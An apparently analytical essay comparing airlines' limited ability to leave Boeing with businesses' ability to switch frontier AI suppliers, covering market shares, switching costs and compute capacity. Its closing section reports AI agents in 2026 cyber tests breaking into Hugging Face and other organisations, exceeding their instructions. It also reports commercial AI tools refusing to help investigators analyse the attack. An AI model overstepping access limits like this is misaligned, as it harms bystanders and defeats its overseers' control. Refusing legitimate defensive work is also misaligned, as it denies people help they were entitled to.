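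In the learning-curve example, a manufacturer would still be some way from recovering its early losses after 451 jets. The example uses invented costs, so it matches the A220 only roughly, but it shows that a jet can have hundreds of satisfied buyers and still be a poor investment.

Some airlines, including Delta and Air France, want Airbus to build a longer A220, which would be closer in size to both Boeing's MAX 8 and Airbus's own A320neo. An independent Bombardier would have had good reason to take sales from both, but Airbus has to consider how many of the new orders would replace orders for the A320neo. Irwin and Pavcnik found the same problem when they simulated the launch of the A380. The A380 could take up to 14.8 percentage points of the long-range wide-body market from Boeing's 747, but it would take even more from Airbus's other wide-bodies.

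### Embraer's escape from Boeing

Boeing responded to Airbus's move in July 2018 by announcing a plan to buy 80 percent of Embraer's airliner business, and the two companies later agreed on a price of $4.2 billion. Embraer's shareholders approved the sale in February 2019, two weeks before the Ethiopian Airlines crash. Throughout the first year of the grounding, an airline that ordered Embraer jets to avoid Boeing could therefore expect to become a Boeing customer anyway.

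Boeing's deal with Embraer collapsed in April 2020. Boeing said Embraer had not met the conditions for the sale. Embraer accused Boeing of looking for a way out because of its finances and the problems with the MAX. If Embraer was right, the crashes helped keep one of Boeing's few possible rivals independent, though Embraer then had to get through the pandemic without Boeing's support.

Size limits Embraer more than range does. According to the USITC, the E195, its largest type, has 112 to 120 seats in a standard layout and can fly 2,450 to 2,850 nautical miles. Most routes flown by jets with 100 to 150 seats are 500 to 1,000 nautical miles long, and Washington to the West Coast is no more than 2,550. The MAX 8 has 178 seats by the USITC's count, about 50% more than the E195. An airline at a crowded airport cannot easily replace two MAX flights with three Embraer flights, and it would need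 more pilots if it did.

Finnair's March 2026 order shows the E195-E2's role as a regional jet alongside larger Airbus aircraft. Finnair (2026) announced a firm order for 18 E195-E2s, with options on 16 more and rights to buy another 12. It also said it planned to buy up to 12 used, older-generation A320s and A321s. FlightGlobal reported that Finnair's regional partner Norra will fly the Embraers, which will have 134 seats. The first three are due from the third quarter of 2027, about a year and a half after the order.

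Finnair's chief executive, Turkka Kuusisto, gave reasons for choosing the E2 other than a shortage of Airbus and Boeing jets. ASDNews' *Finnair Selects Embraer E195-E2, Ordering Up to 46 Aircraft* (2026) quotes him saying that it would strengthen the airline's European network and praising its reliability, comfort and lower carbon emissions. Availability may still have mattered, because a wait of 18 months is short by the standards of 2026, and an airline that buys old A320s may well have been unable to get new ones in time. Air Data News' *Finnair orders up to 46 Embraer E195-E2 jets to replace aging E190* adds that the new jets will take over from 12 older Embraers that entered service from 2006, so most of the firm order replaces jets that Embraer itself made. The options would matter more to Airbus, because Finnair also has 29 A320-family jets to renew, but Finnair has no 737s to replace.

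### COMAC's C919

COMAC's C919 is the only one of these jets close to the MAX 8 in size, with about 158 seats in two classes. It first flew in 2017, but airlines could not fly it commercially in 2019 because the Chinese regulator did not certify it until September 2022. China Eastern began carrying passengers on it in May 2023.

Production has grown slowly. COMAC planned to deliver 75 C919s in 2025, cut that target to 25 during the year and delivered about 15. One difficulty is the jet's dependence on Western parts, above all CFM's engines, which need American export licences. The US government suspended those licences for several weeks in mid-2025 during a trade dispute. A Chinese airline that moves from Boeing to COMAC is therefore still exposed to American politics, because the US government can hold up deliveries of either aircraft.

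Few airlines outside China can consider the C919 until other regulators approve it. In 2025 Florian Guillermet, the head of the European Union's aviation safety agency, said that European certification could take another three to six years. The regulators' caution is reasonable after the MAX, but it also protects Airbus and Boeing from a competitor.

Even in China, COMAC's C919 has not yet replaced imported jets. If COMAC could have built enough aircraft, it would presumably have won some of the orders Chinese airlines have placed with Airbus since 2022, because the state owns both COMAC and the country's largest airlines.

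### How many Boeing orders the others could have filled

Yearly output limits what these manufacturers could have taken from Boeing. The table converts each one's output into the number of MAX 8s with the same total number of seats.

| | Standard seats | Range (nautical miles) | Output in 2019 | As MAX 8s | Recent yearly output | As MAX 8s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A220-300 | 130 | over 2,900 | 48 | 35 | 72–96 | 53–70 |
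| Embraer E195 | 112–120 | 2,450–2,850 | 89 | 58 | about 80 | 52 |
| C919 | 158 | 2,200–3,000 | 0 | 0 | about 15 | 13 |
| 737 MAX 8 | 178 | about 3,500 | 624 | 624 | 474 | 474 |

The seat counts for the first two jets and the MAX 8 come from the USITC, and the recent A220 output comes from Hamilton. The 737 figures cover all versions, at the pre-grounding rate of 52 a month and at the average pace of deliveries in 2026. The conversion counts all of Embraer's jets as E195s, which overstates its total because some are smaller.

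Together, the other manufacturers could have supplied as many seats as 93 MAX 8s in 2019, or 15 percent of Boeing's yearly output. They could now supply the equivalent of roughly 120 to 135, or just over a quarter of it. But they could reach these limits only by abandoning all their existing customers. At the present rate, the A220's unfilled orders alone would take five to seven years to build.

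If instead half of each manufacturer's output had been free, which is still a generous assumption, the A220 and Embraer could have replaced about 230 of Boeing's 2019 MAX orders over five years. That is about 5 percent of Boeing's backlog for the 737 family, using the 2017 figure. Today, with the C919 included, the same assumption gives about 320 jets, or 7 percent of the current backlog, but the C919s would be available almost only to Chinese airlines.

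Airlines may also be unwilling to switch to a jet of a different size. Irwin and Pavcnik estimated that when the price of one wide-body model rose by 1 percent in the late 1990s, rivals designed for the same range gained 1.4 percent in market share on average. Those designed for a different range gained only 0.05 percent. If single-aisle buyers care as much about size as wide-body buyers did about range, a small jet is a poor substitute for the MAX 8 even when it is available.

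A third manufacturer does not have to be as big as Boeing to take sales from it, though. In the earlier example, where the two manufacturers together could build 50 fewer jets a year than airlines wanted, a newcomer with 100 jets to sell would serve the 50 waiting buyers and take another 50 sales from the manufacturer that airlines liked less. Once the shortage is gone, each further jet the newcomer sells takes a sale from the less trusted manufacturer.

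The long queue for new jets would make it hard for a third manufacturer to take sales from Boeing. In the first ten months of 2026, airlines ordered about 1,000 more jets from Airbus and Boeing than the two delivered. By that crude measure, a newcomer would have to build more than 1,000 jets a year before Boeing had any left unsold. The number would be far smaller in a slump, but that is also when a new manufacturer with large debts is most likely to fail.

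### Whether the threat of a newcomer is enough

A new manufacturer might lead Airbus and Boeing to restrain their prices and make better planes, even if it sold few of its own. The two companies may do this to keep a competitor out if they expect high prices or bad products to attract one. The competitor's sales would then greatly understate its influence.

Boeing took the CSeries seriously. In 2016, it cut its price to sell the 737-700 to United when Bombardier was also bidding, and United never bought the CSeries. Boeing then brought a trade case over a Delta order, even though it had no suitable new jet to offer. In Aviation Strategy's view, Airbus and Boeing kept prices down partly to make the market less attractive to newcomers.

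The evidence from United is mixed, however. Bombardier said United had found even the CS100 too big, and the USITC was unsure whether the two jets had been competing. United soon exchanged its 737-700s for larger 737s, so the commissioners found that the discount had cost Boeing no revenue. The discount also did not clearly spread to other customers. All ten buyers who answered the USITC's question said they generally did not know what others paid. A newcomer may therefore get better terms for the airlines it is trying to sell to without helping the others much.

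Benkard's model further supports the argument. It allows one new company to enter the market each year. When several manufacturers competed under that threat, the total benefit to buyers and sellers averaged only 10 percent below the maximum a central planner could achieve. The total benefit was much lower under a monopolist that faced no threat of new competitors.

But this result is about prices and quantities, and is little guide to safety. In Benkard's model, an aircraft's quality changes by chance, for example because of an accident, since there was too little data to model how much manufacturers invest in quality. The companies in the model cannot choose to cut corners, so it cannot show whether fear of a new competitor would stop them.

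The condition for honest trade gives a rough idea of how strong that fear would be. A new jet launched in response to a scandal would take about eight years to reach customers, judging by the CSeries. At an interest rate of 5 percent, losing every customer after eight years would still cost Boeing the equivalent today of 13.5 years of profit. Losing a tenth of them would cost about 1.4 years of profit. So the small size of any likely newcomer weakens the threat more than the delay does.

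A scandal also probably wouldn't bring in a new manufacturer. A company deciding whether to spend $5 billion on a new jet cares mainly about the price it can charge and the number it can sell. It might be more likely to enter the market if Boeing were careful but charged high prices than if Boeing were careless and charged low ones. The new jet would also have no safety record, which is a drawback for an airline that wants to leave Boeing over safety concerns.

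Competition can even make safety worse for a while. Boeing developed the MAX in response to Airbus's A320neo. Another strong rival would have given Boeing's customers an alternative, but it might also have increased the pressure on Boeing to rush.

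## Whether buyers of frontier AI can change supplier

A business can change AI suppliers without waiting years for a factory to build a replacement. It can open an account with a competitor the same afternoon, and many businesses already have one. But few newcomers can afford to train models as capable as those of the frontier AI developers, and at least one of those developers has told investors that it cannot meet demand. Airlines stayed with Boeing mainly because there were few sellers and a lack of spare capacity, so AI buyers may also find it harder to switch than it appears.

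### Who sells to American businesses

Much of the evidence comes from Ramp, an American company that handles corporate cards and invoices and counts how many of its customers pay each AI supplier. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported that 44.8 percent of these customers paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, and 6.3 percent paid SpaceXAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported that 4.5 percent paid Google in the spring, but that figure is probably too low because many businesses get Google's Gemini model with its office software.

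Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) explained that the index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts any payment in a month. A company that spends $20 therefore counts as much as one that spends $20 million. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) cautioned that the index gives little information about the rest of the world.

Revenue is more concentrated. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* reports a combined share almost the same as Boeing and Airbus's share of commercial aircraft. But that figure covers only startups, so it presumably leaves out Google and Microsoft, and it makes the market look more like a duopoly than it is.

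The buyers are concentrated too. Kharazian found that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. Most of them are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Whether AI developers need to fear losing customers therefore depends largely on whether these heavy spenders, at most a few thousand companies, can change supplier.

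### The case that buyers can leave within days

Many businesses already pay more than one AI supplier. In October, 56.8 percent of Ramp's businesses paid for some AI product, 44.8 percent paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. At least 28.6 percent therefore paid both, which is at least 64 percent of Anthropic's customers. Okta, which manages employees' log-ins, found a similar pattern among more than 20,000 organisations. Most of its enterprise customers used more than one AI platform in June 2026, and the share using only one fell by 1.2 percentage points in a single month.

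The lead in capability also changes often, so a dissatisfied buyer usually has a good alternative. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Buyers follow quickly, according to data from Vercel, whose gateway passes developers' requests to many models. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the models had a half-life of about six weeks and that most of the traffic went to models less than two months old.

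But users who replace a model may stay with the same supplier. According to TechRadar's *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 lost ground on the gateway to both OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's own Opus 5. The half-life therefore shows that Vercel's users can replace a model quickly, but it overstates how often they change supplier.

Contracts do little to stop buyers from changing supplier. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, Kharazian wrote that enterprise contracts were "not particularly restrictive" and that customers had the stronger bargaining position. He based this on what businesses had told him, but Anthropic's accounts are consistent with it. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion of $16.3 billion, came from metered use, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing*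 (2026). A metered customer can cut its spending to zero without cancelling anything, whereas an airline usually had to wait until its jet was a year late before it could cancel for free.

Customers' spending does shift within weeks. Anthropic's revenue from tokens, the small pieces of text by which developers measure and bill the use of a model, fell 13 percent among Ramp's customers in September 2026. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, linked Anthropic's weaker third quarter to the quality of its models compared with rivals'. But Anthropic also made its models cheaper to use that month, and the share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic rose slightly, so much of the fall may have come from customers who stayed and paid less.

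The evidence on whether customers leave an AI supplier completely is mixed. Ramp reported in May that 43 percent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor. But Ramp's earlier *Anthropic's breakout month*, which used January data, found that most of Anthropic's new customers were adding it to OpenAI. These findings are hard to reconcile unless many businesses that "switched" kept paying their old supplier. About 4 percent of customers left each developer per month. At a constant rate, that would be 39 percent in a year, far more than the share of customers who left Boeing, but some of those who left may have stopped paying for AI altogether.

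### Open-weight models as a way out

A buyer can also leave the frontier developers and use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. No supplier can switch off a copy that a company runs on its own computers. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. A business that would be satisfied with the frontier models of four months ago therefore loses little by switching, whereas an airline that gave up a MAX in 2019 faced years without a new jet.

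Open-weight models accounted for 56 percent of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in September 2026, up from 10 percent in December 2025. They accounted for only 14 percent of the spending, so customers paid on average almost eight times as much per token for closed models. However, developers who choose their models through a gateway are probably unusually willing to experiment.

Ordinary businesses use open-weight models much less. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) used payments to model-serving platforms, which offer hundreds of models including open-weight ones, as a rough measure of open-weight use. In June, 5.8 percent of businesses that paid for AI used such a platform, and 96.4 percent of those also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. The businesses using these platforms spent about 23 times as much on AI per employee as the median business. Companies seem to use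 cheap models for extra work and simpler tasks while keeping a frontier supplier for the rest.

Buyers might switch to cheaper models if they lost faith in the frontier developers, since they would already have a working alternative. But the four-month gap is an average for general capability, and a company that pays eight times as much for a closed model presumably has tasks for which the cheaper one is not good enough.

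### What a business has to redo

Switching a simple program to a different model may require changing only one line of code. Switching a larger system takes more work, most of which follows a fairly fixed order.

Engineers start by revising the prompts, the written instructions that tell a model what to do. Two models can respond differently to the same wording, so prompts refined for one over several months may work badly with the other. The engineers then test where the new model does worse, ideally on a large set of the company's own tasks with known good answers. A company without such a set must build one or leave its customers to find the mistakes.

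An agent, a model that carries out a series of steps on its own, uses other software to read files, search databases and send messages. The company also has to connect the new model to all of this software and check that the model uses each tool correctly. This is harder for an agent than for a chatbot, because an error in an early step can spoil everything after it.

Security staff must then find out where the new supplier stores the company's data and for how long. The answers can rule out even a very good model. Zvi noted that Anthropic's prospectus discusses problems with data retention for Fable. Buyers also have to judge for themselves whether a model is safe enough for the job, because no American regulator certifies AI models the way the FAA certifies jets before delivery. If a model makes a mistake, the company that deployed it is responsible for the consequences, as Observer's *Dario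 Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) pointed out.

The contract comes last and is often the easiest part. Some buyers don't need a new one, because Amazon and Google sell several developers' models through their cloud services. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through such partners, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026).

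### What the change costs

Few measurements exist of how long it takes to switch models, but one developer has published his. In *I Ship Slower Than the Models Change*, Bartak (2026) reports that when a government banned the model he used overnight, he replaced it in one day, whereas a version upgrade he chose to make took a month. The upgrade might have taken longer partly because it had to be worth making, while the emergency replacement only had to work.

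Bartak's month shows that staying with a supplier costs money too. Developers release new versions and retire old ones, so even a customer who stays has to rewrite prompts and repeat tests. The extra cost of leaving is only what the customer spends beyond the cost of the next upgrade.

Larger companies went through something similar in the summer of 2026, after Anthropic was ordered to block foreign nationals from its top models. Anthropic could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone. Jan Karstens, technology chief at the software company Avantra, told ITPro that teams that had planned for the loss of any supplier "barely noticed", while everyone else "had to scramble".

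Many companies probably belong to the second group. When the automation company Zapier polled 500 American executives, 47 percent said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI vendor shut off its service the next day. A business can depend on one vendor this much even if it pays for several, as most do. If its engineers use Claude and its sales team uses ChatGPT, for example, it has no backup for either.

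By a rough estimate, the cost of changing models matters least to the customers who spend the most. The median firm among Ramp's top 1 percent spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, or about $12 million a year if it has 100 employees. If we assume that changing models takes ten engineers a month each, at $20,000 per engineer, the change costs $200,000, less than 2 percent of the yearly AI bill. The median firm on Ramp spends $16.32 per employee per month, so with 100 employees it pays under $20,000 a year, less than the cost of one engineer for a month. But its employees probably just use a chatbot, which takes little work to replace.

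By the earlier estimate, adding a second aircraft type costs an airline about $100 million. That is 4 percent of the price of 50 jets at $50 million each, and 1 percent of the price of 200. So relative to what each customer spends, the cost of adapting may be about as low for a large airline as for a heavy user of AI. The two buyers differ most in how long they have to wait for the product.

The work of adapting to a new supplier does limit how often a buyer will switch. If the lead changes every seven weeks and each switch takes a month of work, a business that always followed the leader would spend more than half its time migrating. A sensible buyer will ignore most changes of lead, and perhaps some minor grievances with its supplier.

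Companies now sell software called routers to reduce this work. A router sends each request to the model that suits it best, so the customer's own program does not depend on one supplier. The Stack (2026) reported that Ramp released a router in 2026 after building it internally over three years. In Credal's *Ramp's Ian Macomber on Building Model-Agnostic Systems*, Macomber said companies were designing their systems "to flip between foundational models extremely quickly". Ramp's router gives it a commercial interest in the idea that switching is easy, although its payment records do not depend on that idea.

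Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, proposed taking this further by having independent "judge" models rate each available model on qualities that users care about, such as accuracy or bias. A router would use those ratings to assign each request, so a model that became less reliable would lose work without anyone having to decide to leave. Several of the researchers work at Martian, a company that develops routers. The scheme depends on the judges being able to detect the fault, and they could detect an increase in factual errors much more easily than a rare tendency to do something catastrophic.

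### The case that the market is closing

Quirke and colleagues also argued that the cost of training pushes AI towards a market where the winner takes nearly everything. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion in six months on computing for training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Bombardier spent less than that on the whole development of the CSeries.

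A developer must also secure chips, buildings and electricity long before it needs them. Anthropic linked its 2026 revenue to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months earlier. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* described agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity with Amazon and another five with Google and the chip designer Broadcom. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found a twenty-year lease on a Kentucky data centre that will not be finished until 2028. Such contracts can shut out newcomers if the big developers reserve most of the supply. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, analyst Harrison Rolfes named processing power, memory and energy as the company's biggest obstacles.

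The shortage has affected customers too. *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption* (2026) reported that limited computing capacity had made Anthropic's service worse that spring. Anthropic also stopped letting customers use its flat-price Claude subscriptions through other companies' software, so heavy users of such software had to pay separately. If every developer limits use in this way, a customer that changes supplier may face similar limits at the new one.

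Developers are trying to make it harder for customers to switch. Rolfes said Anthropic had to become so deeply integrated into its customers' work that switching would be "almost impossible". Observer reported that the company is adding applications, agents, tools for managing those agents, and engineers who work inside the customer's business. A customer that has handed its prompts, tests and connections to the supplier's engineers may no longer have staff who know how to move them to another supplier.

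Google and Microsoft also hold on to customers by including AI in office software that businesses already use. A business that wanted to get rid of the AI might have to replace its email and documents as well. Okta found that Anthropic, the largest of the new AI companies on its platform, had less than half as many business accounts as Microsoft 365 and less than a tenth as many monthly users. Not everyone on Microsoft 365 uses Microsoft's AI, but Microsoft can offer it to them without finding new customers.

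Most of this describes what the suppliers hope to achieve, but so far their prices look more like those of companies that have to compete. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that the effective price firms paid for tokens had fallen 41 percent since March. Kharazian found another fall of 21 percent in October. Cheaper computing and a shift to smaller models explain some of the decline, but a supplier whose customers couldn't leave could have kept more of the savings.

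A company with enough money can also still enter the market. The share of Ramp's businesses paying SpaceXAI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent in October. But SpaceXAI had what Kharazian called "an immense compute advantage", so its success is weak evidence of how a newcomer without its own data centres would do. Less than 1 percent of the businesses paid France's Mistral.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

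On 28 August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI. SpaceX had just bought Cursor's maker for $60 billion. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed 12 November as the last day. This gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed. OpenAI would not supply any new models in the meantime.

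OpenAI could do this because its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. It said it had to make sure that customers of Astra, its most capable model, kept to its terms of use, and that it could not be confident SpaceX would, since Musk's companies had broken agreements with it before. But SpaceX owns one of OpenAI's rivals, and Musk had recently sued OpenAI, so the notice may have had as much to do with competition as with safety.

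Cursor's co-founder, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" (The Indian Express, *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*, 2026). He said OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of Cursor's traffic. Anthropic promised to increase the computing capacity behind its models in Cursor (Engadget, *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, 2026). Cursor had built its product around a choice of models, so it could lose a leading supplier without much harm.

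Cursor's users could connect their own OpenAI accounts to its chat and agents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026). They would have to pay OpenAI separately, and the connection would not work for autocomplete, background agents or automations. These users could easily replace the model, but it was harder to keep using it when its developer fell out with Cursor's maker.

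An airline that quarrels with Boeing can keep flying the aircraft it owns or leases as long as it can get parts, but a company that rents access to an AI model loses that access as soon as the supplier withdraws it. That risk could discourage AI customers from complaining, which was the main recourse of airlines that could not leave Boeing. However, nothing suggests that OpenAI would cut off an ordinary customer for complaining, and a developer that did so would frighten its other customers.

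The developers can also cut off each other's computing capacity. Cape Fear Advisors reported that Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, and that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic spent an average of about $1.5 billion a month on all its computing in the first half of 2026. SpaceX, a competitor, could therefore withdraw a large part of the capacity Anthropic needs to keep its customers.

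### If a large developer's customers left in one month

In the earlier residual-demand model, a distrusted seller loses no customers while its rivals are sold out. Anthropic reported a similar shortage in its prospectus, saying it had consistently worked in a "compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". If its rivals are equally short of compute and will not reallocate what they have, customers who wanted to leave Anthropic all at once would be stuck, much as airlines were with Boeing.

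But an AI developer uses most of its computing capacity for its own work. Tom's Hardware estimated how Anthropic divided its spending on computing:

| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free use of Claude, at most | $0.64 billion | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $5.93 billion | 66% |

Anthropic keeps about two-thirds of its computing capacity for its own use, but it runs all of it as "a single, shared resource", so it can move capacity from research to customers. Airbus has no comparable reserve of new jets.

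Let *V* be the computing that a developer uses to serve its paying customers, and suppose *n* rivals each use an amount *L* for research and training. If their models need about as much computing for the same work, the rivals can take all the customers by giving up this share of their research:

*V* / (*n* × *L*)

With two rivals like Anthropic, that is 2.38/(2 × 5.93), or 20 percent. If only a tenth of the customers leave, it is 2 percent. These figures are inferred from one company's accounts, and rivals may divide their computing differently.

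Rivals would also have to be willing to give new customers enough computing capacity. Anthropic earned almost $7 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing for paying customers, yet it turned demand away and kept most of its capacity for research. Its shortage is therefore partly its own choice, as the aircraft makers' queues may have been. Rivals that think their future depends on training the next model might raise prices and limit use if many new customers arrived at once.

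Recent growth gives a more cautious estimate of how many customers rivals could absorb. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, or about 13 percent a month, which Zvi considered disappointing. Two rivals of the same size growing at that pace could take in roughly a quarter of Anthropic's customers in one month if they accepted no other new business. They could take in fewer if their models needed more computing for the same work.

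Ordinary idle capacity would add little room for customers changing supplier. AI use on Ramp drops at weekends, and Sundays account for only 6.3 percent of the weekly total, so some machines must stand idle then. But these customers would want the machines on weekdays, when existing customers are using them too.

The remaining customers could follow when their old supplier's machines became available. Unlike Boeing's factories, which cannot build Airbus jets, a data centre can run any developer's models after some engineering work to adapt them to its chips. Cloud companies own many of the machines that Anthropic rents, and would want to rent them to someone else if Anthropic stopped paying. Anthropic's contracts would slow this down, because ending even the SpaceX agreement requires 90 days' notice, and others run for years. So a month is probably long enough for a substantial minority of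 a large developer's customers to leave, but not for all of them, and a year might be long enough for nearly everyone.

Those contracts also mean that losing customers hurts the developer more. Observer, working from a leaked draft of the prospectus, reported that Anthropic had committed to $518 billion of computing over a decade and owed about 80 percent of that whether or not customers used the capacity. After the full filing came out, Tom's Hardware and Zvi put the total near $800 billion. Even on the lower figure, Anthropic owes an average of $41 billion a year regardless of sales, almost as much as its yearly revenue at the pace of mid-2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts these commitments with customers' freedom to leave at any time. In aviation, it is the buyers who sign years ahead and risk their deposits.

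Easy exit has a drawback as a threat, however, because customers who can leave in a day can also return in a day. Under the condition for honest trade, with interest at 5 percent, losing every customer for three months costs a quarter of a year's profit, the same as permanently losing one customer in eighty. Fixed bills, at about $10 billion on average, would make those three months much worse, but Anthropic had $131 billion in hand, according to Zvi. A brief boycott would hurt such a company without threatening its survival. Airlines were slow to leave Boeing, but the few that did committed themselves to another manufacturer for decades.

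### Aircraft and AI models compared

| | Jets above about 150 seats | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Two, with about 90% of the commercial aircraft market | Anthropic and OpenAI lead in paid business use; Google, SpaceXAI and open-weight models also compete |
| Spare capacity | Almost none; both manufacturers have sold years of production | Probably little idle computing, but developers could divert some from research |
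| Waiting time | Often five years or more for a large new order | Minutes to open an account; 12 to 18 months to add computing capacity |
| Switching cost | About $100 million to add an aircraft type, plus the cost of waiting | One day for a forced change in one developer's account; more for complex systems |
| Multi-sourcing | Some large airlines fly both makes, but cannot quickly get more of either | At least 64% of Anthropic's business customers on Ramp also pay OpenAI |
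| Entry | Eight years from launch to first airline service for the CSeries, and $5.4 billion | Billions of dollars for training and computing; SpaceXAI reached 6.3% of Ramp's businesses |
| Approval before sale | Regulators certify each aircraft type | No American equivalent; buyers mostly rely on their own tests and the developer's |

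## Whether buyers of frontier AI punish safety failures

Most businesses could replace their AI developer within weeks, but they will switch over safety only if a failure gives them a reason. In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into other organisations' computer systems, which tested how much customers cared about safety. Earlier that year, some ChatGPT users had deleted the app over OpenAI's work for the US military.

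### The breaches of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI said on 21 July that its pre-release models had done this while it was testing their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). The agents had also accessed a customer's account on the cloud platform Modal, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

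OpenAI's agents also breached an Australian Medicare portal, and Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed breaches of their own. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic's models had entered three organisations' systems during badly configured tests dating back to April.

Hugging Face was a bystander, since it was not using the agents that attacked it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs) reports that he publicly asked OpenAI to release a full record of what the agents had done and to give $100 million of computing power to people building defences. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July.

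Delangue called the breach the first cyberattack by autonomous agents. Some security researchers thought it was mostly human error, because OpenAI may not have isolated its test environment properly. If the fault lay in the test environment, the product OpenAI's customers buy may be as safe as before, but if the models tend to exceed their instructions, customers' own agents might do so too. OpenAI had loosened the models' safety restrictions for the test, so a customer could reasonably expect the version on sale to behave better.

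Hugging Face did turn away from commercial AI during the incident, but because of a safety restriction rather than a safety failure. Jacobs reports that commercial tools refused to analyse the attack because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an open model that it ran on its own computers, to review more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. The restriction lost the commercial tools' developers some work, at least for a few days.

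### What customers did afterwards

Businesses seldom announce that they have dropped a software supplier, so the evidence on how they responded is thin. The news site VentureBeat surveyed companies in August, the month after the breach. Of the 162 companies that named a main platform for running agents, 53 chose OpenAI's, 39 chose Google's and 18 chose Anthropic's (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*).

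OpenAI was therefore still ahead a few weeks after the breach, but the August figures alone don't show whether its lead had grown or shrunk. An earlier survey by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, found that 78 of 100 large companies used OpenAI's models in their operations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*. That survey counted any use, so its result isn't comparable with the August figures.

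The revenue figures are more dramatic but less reliable. In August The Business Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion. In late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, and OpenAI did not respond to Reuters' questions about that figure. The two reports probably used different definitions, or one of them was wrong, because otherwise OpenAI's revenue grew about 75 percent in less than seven weeks.

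Even an accurate figure would not show that customers were indifferent to the breach. Suppose OpenAI's revenue would have grown by 40 percent without the breach, but customers providing a tenth of that revenue left because of it. Revenue would still have grown by 26 percent (1.4 × 0.9 = 1.26). OpenAI also began releasing Astra in early September, and a better model may win more business than a breach loses. Because about 1 percent of businesses provide most of the developers' revenue, thousands of small customers could also leave without much effect on the total.

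Anthropic's figures have the same problem. Its token revenue from Ramp's customers fell in September, after it disclosed its breaches on 30 July, but the lower cost of using its models is a simpler explanation than anger over safety.

Some customers may also have needed more time to switch. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that in VentureBeat's October survey, 70 percent of respondents whose companies had replaced a model in a working system said it took at least a few weeks of extra engineering. A company that decided to leave in August might still have been paying its old supplier in October.

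### The ChatGPT boycott

The evidence that individual users left OpenAI over its conduct is better. The QuitGPT campaign began in late January 2026, when dozens of young, left-leaning activists urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, which relays an MIT Technology Review story, reports that they objected to the $12.5 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife each gave to President Trump's political fund. They also objected to the US immigration agency's use of a ChatGPT-based tool to screen résumés.

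By mid-February more than 17,000 people had signed up on the campaign's website. Some also had complaints about the product. Alfred Stephen, a software developer in Singapore, was already frustrated with ChatGPT's coding when he heard about the donations, which he called "the straw that broke the camel's back".

The boycott grew much larger at the end of February. Anthropic had asked the US government for legal guarantees against using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government refused and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, put the contract's value at $200 million.

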